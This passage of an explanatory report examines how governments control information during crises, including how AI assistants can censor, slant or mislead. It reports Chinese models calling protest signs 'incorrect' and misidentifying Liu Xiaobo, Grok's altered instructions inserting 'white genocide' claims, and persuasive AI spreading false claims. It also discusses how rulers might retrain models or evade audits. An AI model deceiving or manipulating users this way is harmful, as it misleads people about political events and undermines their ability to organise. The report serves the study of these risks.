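The calculation depends on the operators deciding separately, but they share a regulator, fear the same penalties and may send their traffic through the same gateway. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* shows that Iran's traffic fell by nearly 90% in half an hour on 8 January 2026, as the biggest providers went offline together. An operator that refuses may also be too small to carry much of the country's traffic.

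There is little direct evidence that diversity prevents shutdowns. National shutdowns are more common where state-owned providers hold a larger share of internet addresses, but those countries also tend to be less democratic. The mechanism is still convincing because a government can't cut a connection it can't reach, as the Iranian minister's worry about Starlink illustrates. Countries have to build this protection in advance because laying a cable takes years. But a government that plans ahead can undo much of the benefit by forcing traffic through a single gateway.

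### Which defences have the best evidence

The table ranks the defences by the evidence that they reached people or changed events.

| Defence | Best evidence | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign radio | About a quarter of Soviet adults weekly; helped Polish strikes spread in 1980 | One-way, and jamming works in cities | Long rule, and crises where people already listen |
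| Circumvention tools | Millions of daily users in Iran | Mostly fail in a near-total shutdown | Long rule and platform blocks |
| Underground publishing | Helped Solidarity survive martial law | Needs many people willing to risk prison | Long rule |
| Satellite internet | Connected thousands in Iran's blackout | Few terminals, and one dominant company | Sudden crisis |
| Many independent networks | Fewer shutdowns where the state owns less | Fails if operators share a gateway or all obey | Sudden crisis |
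| Courts and legal bans | Restored access in Zimbabwe within a week | Usually too slow, and easy to ignore | Early in a crisis, while courts are independent |
| Economic cost | May have encouraged Iran's partial reopening | Rulers accept it when they feel threatened | Long rule |
| Mesh messaging | Use by protesters in Hong Kong | Short range and poor security | Sudden crisis, within a crowd |

Foreign radio ranks above circumvention tools because historians can point to events it probably influenced, although researchers have also had decades longer to study it. Circumvention tools have better user counts, but Iran's government survived the January protests despite them, and no study has isolated their effect on whether rulers stay in power.

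In a sudden crisis, people can use only the tools they already have, because it is too late to download an app or buy a terminal once the network goes down. Under long rule, people have time to smuggle in equipment and build an audience, but the ruler also has time to train the police and find the weak points in each tool.

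## Could control of AI assistants become control of information?

Whoever controls a widely used AI assistant can influence what its users learn, and China's government already does so. In most countries, though, too few people get their news from assistants for this to decide who holds power.

Circumvention tools help people who know what they are looking for. If an assistant leaves a protest out of its summary of the day's news, its users may never hear about the protest and so have no reason to search for it.

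### Why an assistant is a new point of control

Search engines and social platforms show what other people have published, but an AI assistant writes the answer itself, so whoever controls it can omit a fact or change the emphasis without removing anything from the internet. King and colleagues could measure Chinese censorship because the deleted posts had been public first. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assistant's refusal is visible only to the person who asked. A slanted answer is even harder to detect, because that person may not notice it either.

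Answers can also differ from person to person. An assistant could tell one user that a march has been cancelled and give another the correct time, and nobody would know unless the two compared answers. An assistant that sends messages for its user could also delay an invitation to a meeting or forward it to the police. So far, researchers have found answers that vary by language, subject and the company running the model, but the studies discussed here don't show a government tailoring answers to individuals.

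Assistants answer each user privately, which also has a drawback for plotters. An officer whose assistant tells him the government has fallen doesn't know what other officers' assistants have told them, unless they all use the same one, as in Forethought's military scenario. Control of assistants is therefore better suited to keeping opponents uninformed and isolated from each other than to convincing an army that a coup has succeeded.

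### Who gets news from assistants

About 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, but the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts the figure at 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Most of the growth since 2025 came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports that use for news is not rising in the UK or the US.

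People who use chatbots for news tend to be very interested in news, so most probably have other sources, but many don't check the chatbot's answers against them. Across 27 countries, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and fewer than half of those users (4% of all people) said they always or often clicked through to the original source.

### China's tests for AI models

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to register with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to the think tank CEIAS. Ryan and colleagues describe how a national standard issued in 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, sets pass marks for the political requirements.

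| What the company tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data | No more than 5% "illegal or undesirable information" |
| A manual sample of at least 4,000 items from each body of training data | At least 96% acceptable |
| 1,000 random questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | Fewer than 5% refused |

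The last rule stops a company from passing the test by refusing every question that sounds political. The standard covers 31 categories of risk, including terrorism and obscenity as well as politics. A set of test questions published to accompany the standard classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

### How Chinese models answer

Ryan and colleagues asked four Chinese and two American models to describe each of about 200 photographs and explain its significance, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. Of the photographs, 160 covered 12 sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and protests over the treatment of Uyghurs, and the rest were controls.

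The results depended heavily on who ran the model. Alibaba's model Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images when Alibaba's international service ran it. When an American company ran it, Qwen answered 98% of them in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese. Much of the censorship therefore seems to come from filters that the host adds, but some is in the model itself. The version Alibaba hosted also refused 15% of the prompts in a control group that mostly showed protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches.

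AI models sometimes misled users instead of refusing to answer. In Inter Press Service's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, Fergus Ryan describes showing an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest about human rights in Xinjiang. The model described people "holding signs with incorrect statements".

Text questions produce similar results. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each model every question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10% to 60% of the time, while the other five refused less than 3% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

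The gap was much smaller on less sensitive political questions, which makes it less likely that the cause is just Chinese companies building more cautious or less capable models. The Chinese model that refused least was a version released before the 2023 rules took effect. This suggests that the rules matter, though it is only one model, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved the cause.

Liu and colleagues tested for political control more directly by changing only the place names in a request. Four Chinese models refused 86% of requests about lawful, peaceful political activity in China, but 24% of otherwise identical requests about a foreign country. They also refused 60% of requests for help with organising people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. They refused 54% of requests for help with organising even when it was in support of the government. King and colleagues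 had earlier found that the deletion of posts also targeted collective action.

The models are less selective than the human censors in that study, since they also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. American models showed a weaker version of the pattern, refusing 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. The reasons can't be determined from the study. Someone organising a petition in Shanghai might therefore get less help from an American assistant too.

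Counting only refusals misses part of the control. The Chinese models also avoided helping without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels. They did this in 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

Russia, like China, has such models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer when asked in Russian about political figures.

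Companies can also steer assistants without any government order. In May 2025, Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The incident shows how quickly one change can affect a whole service. Users noticed the change because the answers were off-topic, and a subtler one might have gone unnoticed.

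### State media in the training data

A government can influence assistants it doesn't control, because companies train them on web text and state media publish a great deal of it for free. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced this influence through six studies.

Researchers compared a large public collection of Chinese training text with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded those sites would still leave most of the material in its training data.

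To test whether state-scripted articles change a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, a small model with little Chinese in its original training data, on 6,400 of them. Almost 80% of the time, its answers in Chinese were then more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

Commercial models show signs of the same influence. Reviewers compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their borders, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. People in those countries may also write more favourably about their governments for other reasons, so this comparison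 is weaker evidence than the Llama experiment. However, that experiment may not resemble how companies train much larger models.

State-controlled outlets make up a growing share of the state and public media pages available to AI models. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that this share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025 in English web collections. Part of the increase comes from applying 2025 labels to every year, which counts Voice of America as state-controlled throughout. With 2022 labels, the share still rose from 33% to 82%. The recent jump happened mainly because independent publishers blocked the software that collects web pages. State and public outlets together supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages.

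Assistants also look things up when they answer. In 16 countries, they cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic, according to *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026). Part of the reason may be that some publishers use paywalls or block AI companies' software. If so, they are unintentionally helping governments that offer their articles for free.

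### How persuasive assistants are

The largest persuasion experiments suggest that a short conversation with AI can change people's views, but much of the change fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with an AI system, which in most cases had instructions to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. The most persuasive systems made more factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

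Changing what people do is a harder test of persuasion than changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than people who had discussed a neutral topic with one. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so opinion surveys are a poor guide to who will act.

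Effects seem to shrink further over several months. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that 14% of AI's effect on attitudes remained when researchers contacted people again in September 2026. One of its experiments compared AI with professional fundraisers for Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

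If the 10% of the population who use chatbots for news every week each had a conversation as effective as the one about the petition, roughly 1.3% of the population would act differently (12.8% of 10%). If half the population used assistants for news, the figure would be 6.4%. By comparison, Hitler's radio campaign in early 1933 added an estimated 2.9 percentage points to the Nazi vote. Signing a petition is much easier than joining a protest or a coup, so the effects on such actions would probably be smaller.

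A ruler with years to consolidate power could repeat the message every day, which might make up for the fading. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

### Why a crisis might be different

Volunteers in these experiments were paid to talk to the AI, and according to the petition study, people probably would not engage as much outside a paid survey. They also heard one side without interruption, whereas Turks heard both sides on the night of the 2016 coup attempt.

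The experiments mostly concern opinions about policy. In a coup, an officer wants to know what other units are doing, and a protester wants to know how many people are in the square. An assistant might be more persuasive about such facts, because people have no settled view of them and little time to check. But some are easy to check by phoning a friend or looking out of the window, and one obvious lie could make people distrust everything else the assistant has told them.

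*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning before a conversation with an AI gave people some protection. However, a ruler who controls the assistant would not issue such a warning.

### Ways round a controlled assistant

Competing assistants limit this kind of control only if no single ruler can control them all. China's registered services all have to satisfy the same regulator, so they offer about as much protection as several internet operators that share one gateway.

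People can also avoid a host's filters by running open-weight models on their own computers. The tests of Qwen show how much difference this can make. But changing the host doesn't remove what a model learned in training. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of which had built on Chinese models, and found that none was completely free of Chinese state guidance. Even versions of DeepSeek that developers had modified to remove censorship gave slanted answers. Other governments can add their own restrictions. The report cites local adaptations in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates that censored human rights content or promoted narrower definitions of rights.

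A model running on a laptop would work during an internet blackout, when most circumvention tools don't. It could explain the constitution or translate a leaflet, but it would have no information about that morning's events.

Distrust of official sources offers less protection than it might seem to. According to the Reuters Institute, 20% of people trust news from chatbots, but 44% of chatbot users do. In Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, checking whether a source is reliable is one of the more common uses of chatbots. Some people who distrust state television may therefore be turning to an assistant trained on it. Waight and colleagues worry that assistants hide where state media's claims come from, so readers have no reason to discount them.

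### Would the proposed safeguards survive a determined ruler?

Forethought proposes that AI companies train their systems to refuse to help with coups, let independent auditors inspect those systems, and share their most powerful capabilities with several institutions. It also proposes that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier. Each proposal has a rough parallel in past failed attempts to seize power.

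| Safeguard | Past parallel | How a ruler could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that tell AI to refuse | French pilots flew their aircraft out of Algeria | Retrain the model or replace it |
| Independent audits | A small channel exposed bribery in Peru | Deny auditors access, or ignore them |
| Several suppliers | Turkey had private television, phones and mosques | Put all of them under one authority |
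| Shared access | South Korea's legislators could broadcast as easily as the president | Close other people's accounts |

Some companies already publish rules of this kind. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It gives the same reason as Forethought, that AI could remove the need for many people's cooperation. The constitution applies to models for general use, so specialised ones may have different rules. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or undermining participation in civic life.

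If training a model to refuse works, every copy will refuse, whereas no army can guarantee that all its soldiers will. A failure in that training, however, may affect every copy in the same way. Twenty network operators that decide separately may well include one that refuses an order, but a million copies of a model with the same weakness might give little more protection than a single copy.

Rules also depend on the model recognising what is happening. A system trained to follow the law might have obeyed Yoon's martial law decree at least until the National Assembly voted to lift it. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how AI should interpret the law when different parties make contradictory claims, and that a plotter's requests may look harmless one at a time. It recommends recording how people use the systems and reviewing the records for patterns.

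Audits of assistants would have to cover more than the model. Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each model so that others can check that nobody has altered it. This wouldn't detect changes to the instructions around the model, like the one xAI reported, or to filters, like those that seem to have blocked most of the sensitive images in Alibaba's service, so auditors would also have to keep testing the service people use. In the interview with Inter Press Service, Ryan proposes that companies publish a log with the reasons for each refusal, and that the law protect researchers who test for hidden censorship, since such tests can breach a company's terms of service.

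Having several suppliers would help most if they were in different countries, because the most a government can do to a foreign company is block its service, and people notice when a service disappears. Shared access is easy to withdraw if it depends on an account on a company's computers, and harder to withdraw if other institutions hold their own copies of the model.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that a leader acting alone can't remove others, such as government oversight and contract terms enforced by software, and that leaders may never attempt a coup if they don't see an easy opportunity. The safeguards would probably work best against a sudden coup by outsiders, who would have only hours to retrain a model or take over several companies. They are much weaker against an executive coup, because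 a president can spend years beforehand choosing suppliers, appointing auditors and rewriting rules.
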